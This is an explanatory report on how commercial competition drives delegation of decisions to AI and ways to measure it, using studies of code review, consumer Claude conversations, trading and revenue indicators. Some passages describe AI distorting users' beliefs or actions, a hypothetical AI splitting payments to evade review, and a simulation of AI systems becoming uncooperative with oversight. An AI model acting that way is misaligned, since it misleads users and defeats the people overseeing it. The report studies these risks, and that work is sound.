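Studies of open-source software disagree about how closely people review code written with AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that people merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones, but that pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments on average. Comments may be a poor measure of human attention, though, because review bots wrote about half of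 them at the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026).

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He and colleagues obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

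The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so the increase didn't come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of it.

He and colleagues estimated how much of this came from AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept growing with use, reaching 1.46 times the earlier level in their preferred estimate. Two other methods give smaller increases, one of them not statistically significant. Developers also chose when to start, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is fairly clear.

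Reviewers couldn't keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less detailed. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at roughly half.

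These percentages hide how much reviewing people still did. If the company had 100 pull requests at the start, it would have had 310 at the end, divided roughly like this:

| Human review | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewer approved silently | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number that no colleague looked at grew ninefold. Most of this unreviewed work appeared because the total amount of work grew so much, whereas the company in Hendrycks's story stops checking its AI because the AI has earned its trust. AI-written pull requests were as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, and they took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. Late in the period, the company started sending some changes through AI review and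 automatic approval. This comes closest to letting AI decide without human review, although the developer who submitted the change may still have read it.

Code quality doesn't seem to have collapsed. The share of pull requests that developers merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%, but the share that reversed an earlier change, an obvious sign of a mistake, also fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature. If the extra human reviews would have caught little, the company was right not to pay for them, like the laboratory whose AI improves until checking every scan is a waste of money. But reversals and quick fixes reveal only faults that someone finds soon, not security holes that nobody has exploited yet or working code that nobody at the company understands.

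### Whether the mandate shows competitive pressure

He and colleagues studied only one company and didn't measure competition, so they can't compare it with a firm that has weaker rivals. They also don't estimate a separate effect of the mandate, because everyone received it on the same day and they couldn't distinguish its effect from that of anything else that changed at the company around then. After that date, output rose by only about 10% once they accounted for each developer's own use of AI.

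It isn't clear why the company set the target. It sells customer support software to other businesses, a field where AI is an obvious threat, so its leaders may well have feared falling behind. They may also have wanted more software for the same wages, or been following a fashion. He and colleagues mention that Shopify had made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of its staff (two months before this company's email) and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools.

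The case is better evidence of what happens to review when managers demand speed than of whether competition makes them demand it. The target was based on the number of merged pull requests, whether or not anyone had read them. A manager at a monopoly might choose the same target if their bonus depended on output. To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would need similar records from many firms, including some that gained or lost a close rival for reasons unrelated to AI.

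### Decisions in private conversations

People also hand over decisions outside work. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their values.

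A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the study mostly measures the *potential* for each of these:

- Reality distortion potential arises when the AI could give someone false beliefs, for example by confirming that their colleagues are conspiring against them.
- Value judgement distortion potential arises when someone leaves moral judgements to the AI, such as whether they are a good person.
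- Action distortion potential arises when someone leaves decisions or actions that involve their values to the AI, for example by sending a partner messages that it wrote word for word.

The third of these is the closest to delegation. On this definition, neither losing a skill nor taking advice is disempowering by itself. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite navigator is no less empowered.

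One Claude model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe".

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two kinds each occurred in between 0.01% and 0.1%. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written. They found distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, and distorted beliefs in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, because many people who regret following advice never go back to say so. At 100 million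 conversations a day, a rate of 0.018% would mean 18,000 conversations with distorted actions daily.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all conversations. So the rate was among the lowest in the field where people let AI do the most work. On this definition, a programmer who lets Claude write a function gives up much less of their own judgement than someone who lets it decide whether they should leave their partner.

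Competition can't easily explain the relationship conversations, since people who ask an AI what to text an ex usually aren't under commercial pressure. They may ask because they like the answers. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this could be because different people were sending ratings. If users prefer an AI that decides for them, a developer competing for users has a reason to build one, but the study doesn't test whether any developer has done so.

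Sharma and colleagues suggest this could also affect the economy. Before people compete with AI working alone, they will compete with people who use AI. If those people win because they are faster, but their work doesn't reflect their own values, more and more of the economy's output could drift away from what anyone wants. This extends Kulveit and colleagues' argument, and the conversations don't provide evidence for it.

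### Surveys that link competition to adoption

Management researchers have studied for decades whether competition makes firms adopt new technology. They typically ask managers to rate, on a scale of perhaps 1 to 7, how much they agree with statements such as "we would lose customers to our rivals without this technology". They average each manager's answers into a score for competitive pressure and test whether firms with higher scores are more likely to have adopted the technology.

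In 2006, Kevin Zhu, Kenneth Kraemer and Sean Xu published a study of how 1,857 firms in 10 countries adopted and used the internet for business. Competition made firms more likely to consider and adopt the technology, but less likely to make it a routine part of their work. Zhu and colleagues suggest that too much competition can lead firms to chase the latest technology before they have learned to use what they already have. If AI is similar, competition might increase the number of firms that use AI while reducing the number that depend on it.

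This kind of survey is weak evidence that competitive pressure causes adoption. The same manager often reports both the pressure and the adoption, and a manager who has just spent a lot of money on AI has a reason to say that rivals left no choice. AI is also more useful in some industries than in others. Suppose it reads insurance claims well but can't do plumbing repairs, so 60% of insurers adopt it and only 10% of plumbers do. Insurers will then report more AI use among their rivals than plumbers will. In a survey of both, pressure from rivals would predict adoption even if no firm had copied another.

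### High-frequency trading as a speed race

Competition more clearly took people out of individual decisions in stock markets. High-frequency trading firms use programs that buy and sell within millionths of a second, and nobody approves each order. Some of their profits come from trading after a price has changed in one place but before it changes in another, which only the fastest firm can do.

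The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim measured this race in a 2015 paper, using two investments that track the same US share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. In 2005, a typical gap between the two prices lasted 97 milliseconds. By 2011 it lasted 7 milliseconds, but the profit from each gap had hardly changed. Firms' heavy spending on speed had only raised the speed needed to win. One company spent about $300 million on a new cable between the two cities to cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

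In a 2022 paper, Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill used London Stock Exchange records that included the orders that arrived too late. They found about one race a minute for each large company's shares, most often lasting 5 to 10 microseconds. Races accounted for about a fifth of all trading. The prize in each was tiny, but they estimated that such prizes total about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. A person takes around a quarter of a second to react, 25,000 times as long as a 10-microsecond race, so a firm that had someone approve each order would lose every race.

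Competition doesn't explain all of the automation, because computers were also cheaper than floor traders and made trading cheaper for customers. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld found in 2011 that algorithmic trading had narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies' shares. Lower costs alone would eventually have moved most trading to computers, but they wouldn't have made it worth $300 million to save three milliseconds.

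Removing people also let mistakes grow quickly. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 1,000 points, about 9% below its opening level, and regained most of the loss within minutes. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

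Exchanges and regulators responded with limits on what the programs can do. A US rule adopted in 2010 requires brokers to check orders automatically against preset limits, and regulators fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. Since 2013, US exchanges have paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a set band. Since 2018, the European Union has required trading firms to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

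These rules limit the damage a program can do before someone steps in, without returning individual trading decisions to people. Because the rules apply to every firm, no firm falls behind its competitors by obeying them. Similar rules might work for AI agents that make payments or place orders. But trades are unusually easy to control, since they all go through a few exchanges and some can be undone, unlike a missed tumour. After the crash of May 2010, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

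Few other businesses compete on speed to this extent. A bank that takes an extra hour to approve a mortgage loses some, but not all, of its customers to faster banks. For most decisions, there is still time for human review, which depends on whether the firm can afford it.

### Lower cost, convenience and fashion

Lower cost is the most obvious alternative to competition as an explanation for delegation, and it probably explains much of the delegation in the data. Like the laboratories that read scans, a firm saves money by dropping review whether or not it has competitors, so competition affects the decision only if managers would otherwise have kept the reviewers.

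Better AI can also explain the timing of some changes. Anthropic already had close rivals in February 2026, when Claude led under 1% of its research. By August, that share had grown 26-fold. Competition can't have intensified that much in six months, but Claude could have become able to do many more tasks. Competition might still explain why Anthropic started using the improved models so quickly.

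Convenience explains why people delegate when no money is at stake, as in many of the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied. It may also explain why experienced users of Claude Code stop approving each step, since approving is tedious and the agent is usually right.

*Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) asked Americans how much AI involvement they would want in 100 tasks, from none to full automation. Most wanted a person to lead and the AI to assist, and the average answer did not favour full automation for any task. Trust in the AI predicted people's answers better than the task's difficulty or risk did. The survey predates capable chatbots, and each task got only about five answers. But if people still feel this way and delegate anyway, something must be overriding their preference. It could be competition, an employer's instructions, or the common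 habit of doing what is easy instead of what one says one wants.

Fashion is the hardest explanation to rule out because it looks so much like competition. A chief executive who orders staff to use AI because other chief executives have done so will say that the company has to keep up with its rivals. One way to tell the two apart is to see whether a firm disappointed by AI can drop it without losing customers to rivals that have made it work. If it can, it was following a fashion.

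The slow pace of adoption is some evidence against strong competitive pressure. In August 2025, fewer than one US firm in ten used AI to produce anything, so most firms evidently weren't losing enough business to be forced to use it. Even the company that He and colleagues studied, which paid for unlimited AI tools, took ten months to double its output, and adopting AI had no clear effect on output in its older code. He and colleagues compare this to the computers of the 1970s to 1990s, which brought gains only after firms had reorganised their work around them. But one would also expect slow adoption early in a competitive process, before the firms that have reorganised start taking customers from those that haven't. It would be more reassuring if firms that kept human review were still holding on to their customers after several years of competing with firms that didn't, but nobody seems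 to have checked whether they are.

Of the cases here, AI research may be the most similar to high-frequency trading, since a few companies are racing each other and a lead of several months is valuable. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has reproduced a statement about the automation of AI research that says every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The statement includes no measurements, and stressing the pressure strengthens its request for help in making a slowdown possible. But Claude was already leading a quarter of Anthropic's research when the company's chief executive called for the industry to slow down.

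## Ways to measure economic value, competition and delegation

No test measures commercial pressure directly, so tracking it requires indicators, which are quantities that people measure regularly because they expect them to change before or along with a risk. Company accounts, model rankings and software logs provide several possible indicators, all of which can mislead.

### Revenue and value to the developer

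Revenue is the easiest measure of a model's economic value. AI companies often publicise a figure called annualised revenue:

annualised revenue = 12 × revenue in the latest month

Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, publishes *Leading AI companies*, a set of databases that includes revenue, funding, staff and computing power. Many revenue figures for AI developers, including the nearly $20 billion that Gallagher gives for Anthropic in early 2026, are unaudited and come from press reports or the companies' own statements.

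Annualised revenue also exaggerates what a growing company has earned. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. A company growing steadily at that rate that earned $100 million last month would report annualised revenue of $1.2 billion, but would have earned only about $515 million over the past twelve months. Revenue is also hard to attribute to any one model, because a single subscription usually covers several.

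Revenue leaves out what a model is worth to the company that built it. One way to estimate this is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's own software engineers. If the company has *N* engineers who each cost *w* a year, its AI replaces extra staff who would cost about

(uplift − 1) × *N* × *w*

The AI Futures Project collects estimates of uplift that vary widely. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, which is probably too high. For 1,000 engineers who cost $500,000 each, the uplift would be worth between $20 million and $1.5 billion a year.

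### Customers' dependence

A customer depends on a model to the extent that losing it suddenly would cause harm:

dependence = loss per day × days needed to replace the model

A software company might lose $20,000 a day without the model but switch to a rival's model in two days, so its dependence is $40,000. A hospital group might lose $50,000 a day and need 60 days to bring back and retrain staff, so its dependence is $3 million. If the hospital group pays the developer only a tenth as much as the software company, ranking customers by revenue would be seriously misleading.

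Customers can estimate in surveys what they would lose without the model, but many will never have tried to work without it. An outage provides better evidence. During one, firms that pass requests to several developers' models can see which customers switch to another model within minutes and which stop sending requests.

The main flaw is that the time needed to switch depends on what else is available. If a regulator withdrew every model that shared a dangerous defect, the software company couldn't move to a rival in two days. It would help to measure dependence twice, once for losing this model and once for losing all similar models.

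### The cost of pausing

A developer that delays a new model for two months doesn't lose two months of revenue, because it can go on selling its current models. Suppose these earn $1 billion a month and the new model would raise that to $1.3 billion. The delay costs the extra $300 million a month, or $600 million in total. In general,

cost of pausing = sum over all affected months of (revenue without the pause − revenue with it)

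Rivals add to the cost because customers who leave may stay away after the delay ends. Suppose customers worth 10% of revenue leave at the start of the delay and return after a year. The developer then earns $0.9 billion a month during the delay and $1.17 billion a month for the next ten months, when it could have earned $1.3 billion throughout. The cost is

2 × $0.4 billion + 10 × $0.13 billion = $2.1 billion

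Of this, $600 million is the value of having the new model earlier, and the other $1.5 billion is due to competition. Withdrawing a model that is already on sale gives different results:

| Two-month pause | Monthly revenue without it | Monthly revenue during it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the new model, and no customers leave | $1.3 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Delay the new model, and 10% of customers leave for a year | $1.3 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.1 billion |
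| Withdraw the current model, and customers use an older one | $1.0 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Withdraw the current model with nothing to replace it | $1.0 billion | $0 | $2.0 billion |

The developer loses all its revenue for two months only in the last row. Its lost profit would be smaller than these figures because answering customers' requests takes computing power. A developer that was already turning customers away, as OpenAI was in September 2026, would also lose less.

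The main problem with measuring the cost of a pause as lost revenue is that nobody can observe a developer's revenue both with and without the pause. The developer has to forecast one of the two, and it has a reason to forecast a high cost when it wants weaker rules. An auditor could compare its estimate with the forecasts it gave investors before the safety problem arose. Lost revenue also leaves out gains that don't appear as sales, such as being first to build AGI.

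### The leader's margin

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes it possible to convert a lead into months:

margin in months = 12 × (leader's score − best score of any rival company) / 14

In data up to June 2026, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.0. The unrounded difference of 0.29 points puts Claude Fable 5 about a week behind. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 155.1, was a little over five months behind.

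Each score is uncertain by several points, so the index can't detect a lead of one week. The news site ProPakistani reports a version of the ranking with Claude Fable 5 ahead by 161 to 160. The sensible reading is that the two companies were level.

Converting a gap in points into months is also imprecise. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been 8 points behind the best closed models on average. At 14 points a year, that would be a lag of nearly seven months, but Epoch AI puts it at four. One likely reason is unusually fast progress. The highest score rose from 154.7 in December 2025 to 161.3 in April 2026, a rate of 18 points a year. It is safer to look up when the leader first reached the rival's current score.

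Other rankings can give a different order. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes an annual report on AI, uses scores based on people's votes between pairs of answers. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. With a difference of *d* points, people should prefer the higher-rated model with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

so they would choose Anthropic's over OpenAI's only 53% of the time. xAI was second in this ranking, but its Grok 4.3 Beta, released in April, was about nine ECI points behind the leader, or nearly eight months at the usual rate.

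When models are this close in performance, Stanford HAI expects companies to compete more on cost, reliability and specialised uses. Epoch AI thinks a company will soon lose its market advantage if it stops improving its models, because models that run on a home computer catch up with the leading ones within about a year. A company may therefore feel strong pressure even when it is well ahead on benchmarks. Benchmark rankings also mostly cover released models, while a developer may be reacting to a competitor's launch it expects next week.

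### Changes of leader and time between releases

Epoch AI counts 17 changes in the top model on its index from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for 352 days.

This count exaggerates the rivalry between companies because a company can overtake itself. Between September 2024 and October 2025, the lead passed from o1-mini to o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. All of these are OpenAI models except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is Google's. The leading model changed six times in 13 months, but the leading company changed only twice. A better indicator would be

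changes of leading company / years observed

which gives about 1.9 a year for that period, instead of 5.6 for models. It would also help to ignore changes smaller than the index can measure reliably. Even then, a company that never loses the lead may be under heavy pressure if it has to hurry to stay ahead of a close rival.

The time between a company's releases is easier to measure because release dates are public. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, followed by Opus 4.7 after another 70 days and Opus 4.8 after another 42. The company seems to be speeding up, but the updates also became smaller, and smaller updates may need less testing. Opus 4.6 raised the ECI score by 5.9 points, Opus 4.7 by 0.8 and Opus 4.8 by 2.0.

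Launches close together might be a sign that companies are responding to each other, though some will fall close together by chance because so many developers release models so often. For example, Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek all released models between 16 and 24 April 2026.

### Concentration and rivalry

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the companies' squared market shares, usually in percentage points, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Under US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800.

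Consider two invented markets:

| | Two companies | Ten companies |
|---|---|---|
| Market share of each | 50% | 10% |
| HHI | 50² + 50² = 5,000 | 10 × 10² = 1,000 |
| What they sell | Nearly identical models, with no contract | Models for different professions, on three-year contracts |
| Customers a company loses by launching a month late | 40% | 2% |

The market with two companies is five times as concentrated, but a company there loses 20 times as large a share of its customers if it delays by a month. Treating low concentration as a sign of strong pressure would therefore rank the two markets in the wrong order. The HHI is more useful for estimating how many companies would have to agree to slow down.

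Market shares can be based on revenue, users or the amount of text that models process, and the results may differ a lot. The HHI also depends on what counts as one market, since a company that dominates consumer chatbots may sell very little to programmers.

Business surveys could measure the share of customers who change their main supplier each quarter, which is a more direct measure of rivalry. But this share can be low either because customers are locked in or because competitive pressure is so strong that every company immediately matches its rivals' launches, leaving customers little reason to switch.

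### Four indicators of delegation

Firms could measure delegation with records they often have already:

| Indicator | Formula | Data source | Invented reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions without approval | Unapproved actions / all actions | AI agents' permission logs | 950 of 1,000 payments, or 95% |
| Review time | Reviewers' total time / decisions reviewed | Times recorded by review software | 12 hours for 2,400 decisions, or 18 seconds each |
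| Override rate | AI decisions that reviewers change / decisions reviewed | Review records | 18 of 2,000, or 0.9% |
| Return time | (People needed − people available) / people trained per week | Staff records and drills | 100 people short, training 10 a week, or 10 weeks |

The share of actions taken without approval counts every action equally. Suppose the 950 unapproved payments are for $100 each, and a person approves the other 50, which are for $10,000 each. The AI makes 95% of the payments without approval, but those payments are only 16% of the money. Weighting payments by value corrects this, though an AI that wanted to avoid review could then split a large payment into many small ones.

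If a careful review takes 90 seconds, an average of 18 seconds per decision may mean that reviewers are careless. It may also mean that they spend five minutes on the hardest 5% of decisions and three seconds on each of the others, like the laboratory that has people check only the hardest scans. A firm should therefore record how review times vary, as well as the average. Even a long review time doesn't prove that the reviewer was paying attention, because they may have left the screen open while they were away.

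### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

If reviewers seldom change the AI's decisions, the AI may be very good or the reviewers may not be checking. Leaving aside correct decisions that reviewers change by mistake,

override rate = AI's error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch

Two banks that use AI to approve loans could have the same override rate for opposite reasons:

| | Careful bank | Careless bank |
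|---|---|---|
| AI decisions that are wrong | 1% | 9% |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 90% | 10% |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Wrong decisions that get through | 0.1% | 8.1% |

The careless bank lets through 81 times as many errors. A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the AI has improved or that the reviewers have stopped checking its output.

A bank can measure what share of the AI's errors its reviewers catch by planting wrong decisions, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. If it plants 200 and reviewers catch 20, they are catching about 10% of errors. If reviewers override 0.9% of the AI's decisions, the AI is then wrong about 9% of the time, or somewhere between 6% and 14% allowing for chance. The planted errors have to look like the AI's real mistakes, and the bank has to remove them before they affect anyone.

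It could also keep a random sample of old decisions and have experts check them again with more time or better tools. EleutherAI, an AI research group, recommends something similar for AI models. It finds that developers who test an old model with newer methods discover misbehaviour that the original tests missed.

### Returning to human operation

One measure of whether a firm could still return decisions from AI to people is how long the change would take. Suppose a bank's AI decides 2,000 loan applications a day, and a person would need half an hour for each. The bank would need 125 people working eight hours a day to replace the AI. If it still has 25 trained people and can train 10 more each week, the change would take 10 weeks.

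This assumes that the remaining 25 can still do the job, which the bank could test by switching off the AI for a day. A successful drill may be misleading if the staff knew about it in advance and prepared. Ten banks might each plan to hire the same former loan officers, so any one bank could return in 10 weeks, but all ten together could not. A regulator would therefore have to add up the banks' plans instead of checking them separately.

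### Published attempts to measure disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues come closest to measuring disempowerment, by reporting the share of conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found signs of severe vulnerability, such as a personal crisis, in about one in 300 conversations. Rates of disempowerment were mostly higher when vulnerability or similar conditions were present, so these conditions might work as early indicators.

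However, they measure what happens to a person in one situation, not the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. The measure could also miss a bank's declining ability to work without AI, because lost skills alone don't count.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture, calculated as a weighted average of four scores: how much popular culture people create, how much of its distribution they decide, how much they interact with each other instead of with AI, and how diverse the AI's output is. Sahoo gives no measured values for any country.

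An average like this can hide a large change. With equal weights, scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7 give an index of 0.7. If the share of culture that people create fell from 0.8 to 0.5 while diversity rose from 0.7 to 1.0, the index would stay the same. Sahoo partly addresses this by also tracking each score separately. But diverse output isn't evidence of human influence, because an AI could produce varied films without anyone's involvement.

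*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes indicators for governments, including how much longer officials take to decide than the AI takes to make a recommendation, and how often they challenge its recommendations. Sahoo treats a falling rate of challenges as a sign that people are losing the capacity to decide. Like the override rate, this measure is ambiguous, because officials would also challenge fewer recommendations if the recommendations improved.

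The paper also simulates how long it would take for people to lose this capacity for good. The results depend on two assumed rates of loss:

| Scenario | Yearly loss with full delegation | Yearly loss from lack of practice | Simulated point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3% | 2% | 40 to 50 years |
| Baseline | 8% | 9% | 15 to 20 years |
| Fast | 15% | 15% | 8 to 12 years |

Sahoo takes the loss rates from research on topics such as outsourcing and skill loss, not from governments that delegate to advanced AI. In the model's main equation, next year's capacity equals this year's capacity minus these losses. The equation includes no way for a government to regain capacity by training people, so the simulation isn't evidence that the loss is irreversible.

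In Sahoo's historical data, US federal spending on prevention and planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. But most of that decline happened before governments had capable AI to delegate to. The paper also gives these amounts as 86% and 52% of total federal spending, which can't be right because the US government spends trillions of dollars a year.

EleutherAI simulates whether the AI systems that build new AI will keep cooperating with human oversight. Under the simulation's central assumptions, about 25% of these systems' work ends up uncooperative. The simulation doesn't try to track gradual disempowerment, but one finding matters for anyone who does. Every simulated future that goes well has a counterpart that goes badly and produces almost the same observed misbehaviour, so an indicator could be accurate and still not show which future people are heading for.

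*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures how much a person's actions affect what happens next, using the mutual information between those actions and later states of the world. Someone who can choose between four buttons with four different results has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of influence. If an assistant makes every button produce the same result, this falls to zero. The measure can also detect a loss when all four results still occur but the assistant decides which one.

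*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) objects that this kind of measure ignores what people want. By that measure, losing a choice between four nearly identical breakfasts is as bad as losing a choice between four careers. Calculating influence is also practical only in simple settings, since nobody can list all of a voter's possible actions and their effects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* uses a scale from 0 to 1 only as shorthand for humanity's influence and doesn't assign a value. A score of 0.5 could mean that everyone has half a say or that half of humanity has none.

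### Whether economic value adds anything to capability

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that the leading AI company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points:

revenue = earlier revenue × 10^(points gained/15)

Each point therefore adds about 17%. If this always held, tracking revenue would add nothing to a capability test.

The relationship is probably much looser than that. Two things that both grow quickly for several years will appear closely related even if neither affects the other. The AI Futures Project notes that its formula leaves out how much computing power a company devotes to customers and how much profit it makes on serving them. It forecasts that revenue will grow five- to sevenfold a year while the index rises by 15 points, so it doesn't expect the tenfold pattern to continue.

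The formula also describes one leading company over time, while a framework has to compare companies at the same moment. OpenAI and Anthropic had almost equal ECI scores in June 2026, so capability couldn't explain any difference in their revenue. A useful measure of economic value would be the part that capability doesn't predict:

unexplained value = log₁₀(actual revenue / revenue predicted from capability)

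If the formula predicts $10 billion for two companies and they earn $20 billion and $5 billion, their unexplained values are +0.3 and −0.3.

This shows that revenue contains extra information, but not that the information is about risk. For that, companies with higher unexplained value would also have to weaken their safeguards more, or their customers would have to review fewer decisions. A simple comparison of high- and low-revenue models could easily give the wrong answer. Suppose researchers obtain records for 40 releases and find how many planned safety tests the developers skipped:

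| | Less capable models | More capable models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 low-revenue models | 4% skipped (16 models) | 10% skipped (4 models) | 5.2% skipped |
| 20 high-revenue models | 4% skipped (4 models) | 10% skipped (16 models) | 8.8% skipped |

Developers skipped more tests on high-revenue models overall, but revenue made no difference between equally capable models. The researchers would have to fit something like

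share of tests skipped = *a* + *b* × capability + *c* × unexplained value + *d* × closeness of nearest rival

Economic value adds predictive information if *c* is reliably above zero and the equation predicts later releases better with economic value than without it. The same test applies to competition, using *d*. Revenue isn't known before a release, so the researchers would need to use the developer's forecast or, preferably, its estimated cost of pausing.

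A moderate effect (a correlation of 0.3) would take about 85 releases to detect reliably. If researchers studied only models that reached the top of the ECI, collecting that many would take about 12 years at the recent rate. Including every major release would be much faster, but developers would have to share their testing records.

Even a clear correlation between higher earnings and less testing wouldn't show which came first, because a developer that skips tests can launch sooner and so may earn more. Better evidence would come from events that change the pressure on a developer without changing its model. If a developer cut its planned testing from 20 days to 14 the day after a rival launched unexpectedly, the model's capability couldn't explain the cut. One case might be a coincidence, so researchers would need to compare changes to testing plans after many such launches with changes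 in ordinary weeks.

Price cuts could provide a similar test for customers. When a developer makes an unchanged model much cheaper, its value to customers rises. If firms using it then let it make more decisions without review, and similar firms using other models don't, economic value has affected delegation in a way that capability tests would miss.

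## Using the measures in a safety framework

A framework could use measures of commercial pressure in at least four ways. It could track pressure as a risk category with its own threshold. It could require stronger safeguards at a given capability level when the developer is under pressure. It could send a release to outside reviewers when pausing would be expensive, or it could have a government or another third party measure the pressure. No developer seems to have adopted any of these, so any comparison has to rely on hypothetical cases and precedents from other industries.

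Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each earn $1 billion a month, and each has planned 30 days of testing for a new model at the High level for cyber offence. Alder's nearest rival is nine months behind, so its customers would stay through a two-month delay, which would cost it $600 million, or 5% of its annual revenue. Birch's nearest rival is two weeks behind, so the same delay would lead a tenth of its customers to leave for a year and would cost it $2.1 billion, or 17.5% of its annual revenue. If they lost AI, Alder's customers could return to human operation in two weeks, while Birch's would need 30 weeks. Under OpenAI's framework, both models would need the same safeguards.

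### Pressure as a category or a modifier

With a tracked category, each developer measures the commercial pressure it is under and compares it with a threshold. For example, a developer might exceed the threshold if a two-month delay would cost it more than 10% of annual revenue. Birch is above this threshold and would have to protect its decisions from that pressure before releasing the model. It could set a testing schedule that managers can't shorten, and give the release decision to people whose bonuses don't depend on sales.

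This design is weak because its threshold doesn't measure danger. A company selling a translation app in a price war would cross it too, even though its model could hardly hurt anyone. Halting the model, the usual last resort in a framework, would also make the reading worse, because Birch would lose customers during the halt and be even less able to withstand the next delay. Halting a model that is too good at hacking doesn't make it better at hacking.

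A modifier avoids both problems because it leaves the capability thresholds unchanged and raises the standard of proof. Nothing changes for the translation app, which never reaches High. Birch's model does reach High, and Birch has to produce more evidence than Alder that its safeguards work.

The case for this rests on the worry that people under pressure settle doubtful results in their employer's favour. Suppose 10% of models reach testing with inadequate safeguards. Alder's testers wrongly pass a tenth of these and Birch's testers wrongly pass three-tenths, while both pass every model with adequate safeguards. After a pass at Birch, the chance that the safeguards are inadequate is

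10% × 30% / (10% × 30% + 90%) ≈ 3.2%

compared with 1.1% at Alder. If Birch had to pass a second test, by a team that was just as lenient but worked independently, the chance would fall to 1.0%. But if the second team simply followed the first, it would stay at 3.2%, and two teams with the same boss might well agree too often.

Birch could run both tests at once, so the extra requirement would take more staff but no more time. A modifier that added weeks would be harder to enforce, because time is a pressured developer's scarcest resource.

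Bank regulators already use something similar. When lending across a whole economy grows unusually fast, they can make every bank fund more of its loans with shareholders' money, including banks whose own loans look sound. Regulators have long records of financial crises to help them decide when to do this, but nobody has comparable records for AI. The figure of three-tenths for Birch's testers is a guess, and if the real difference between the two teams is small, the second test is mostly wasted.

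### Outside review and monitoring

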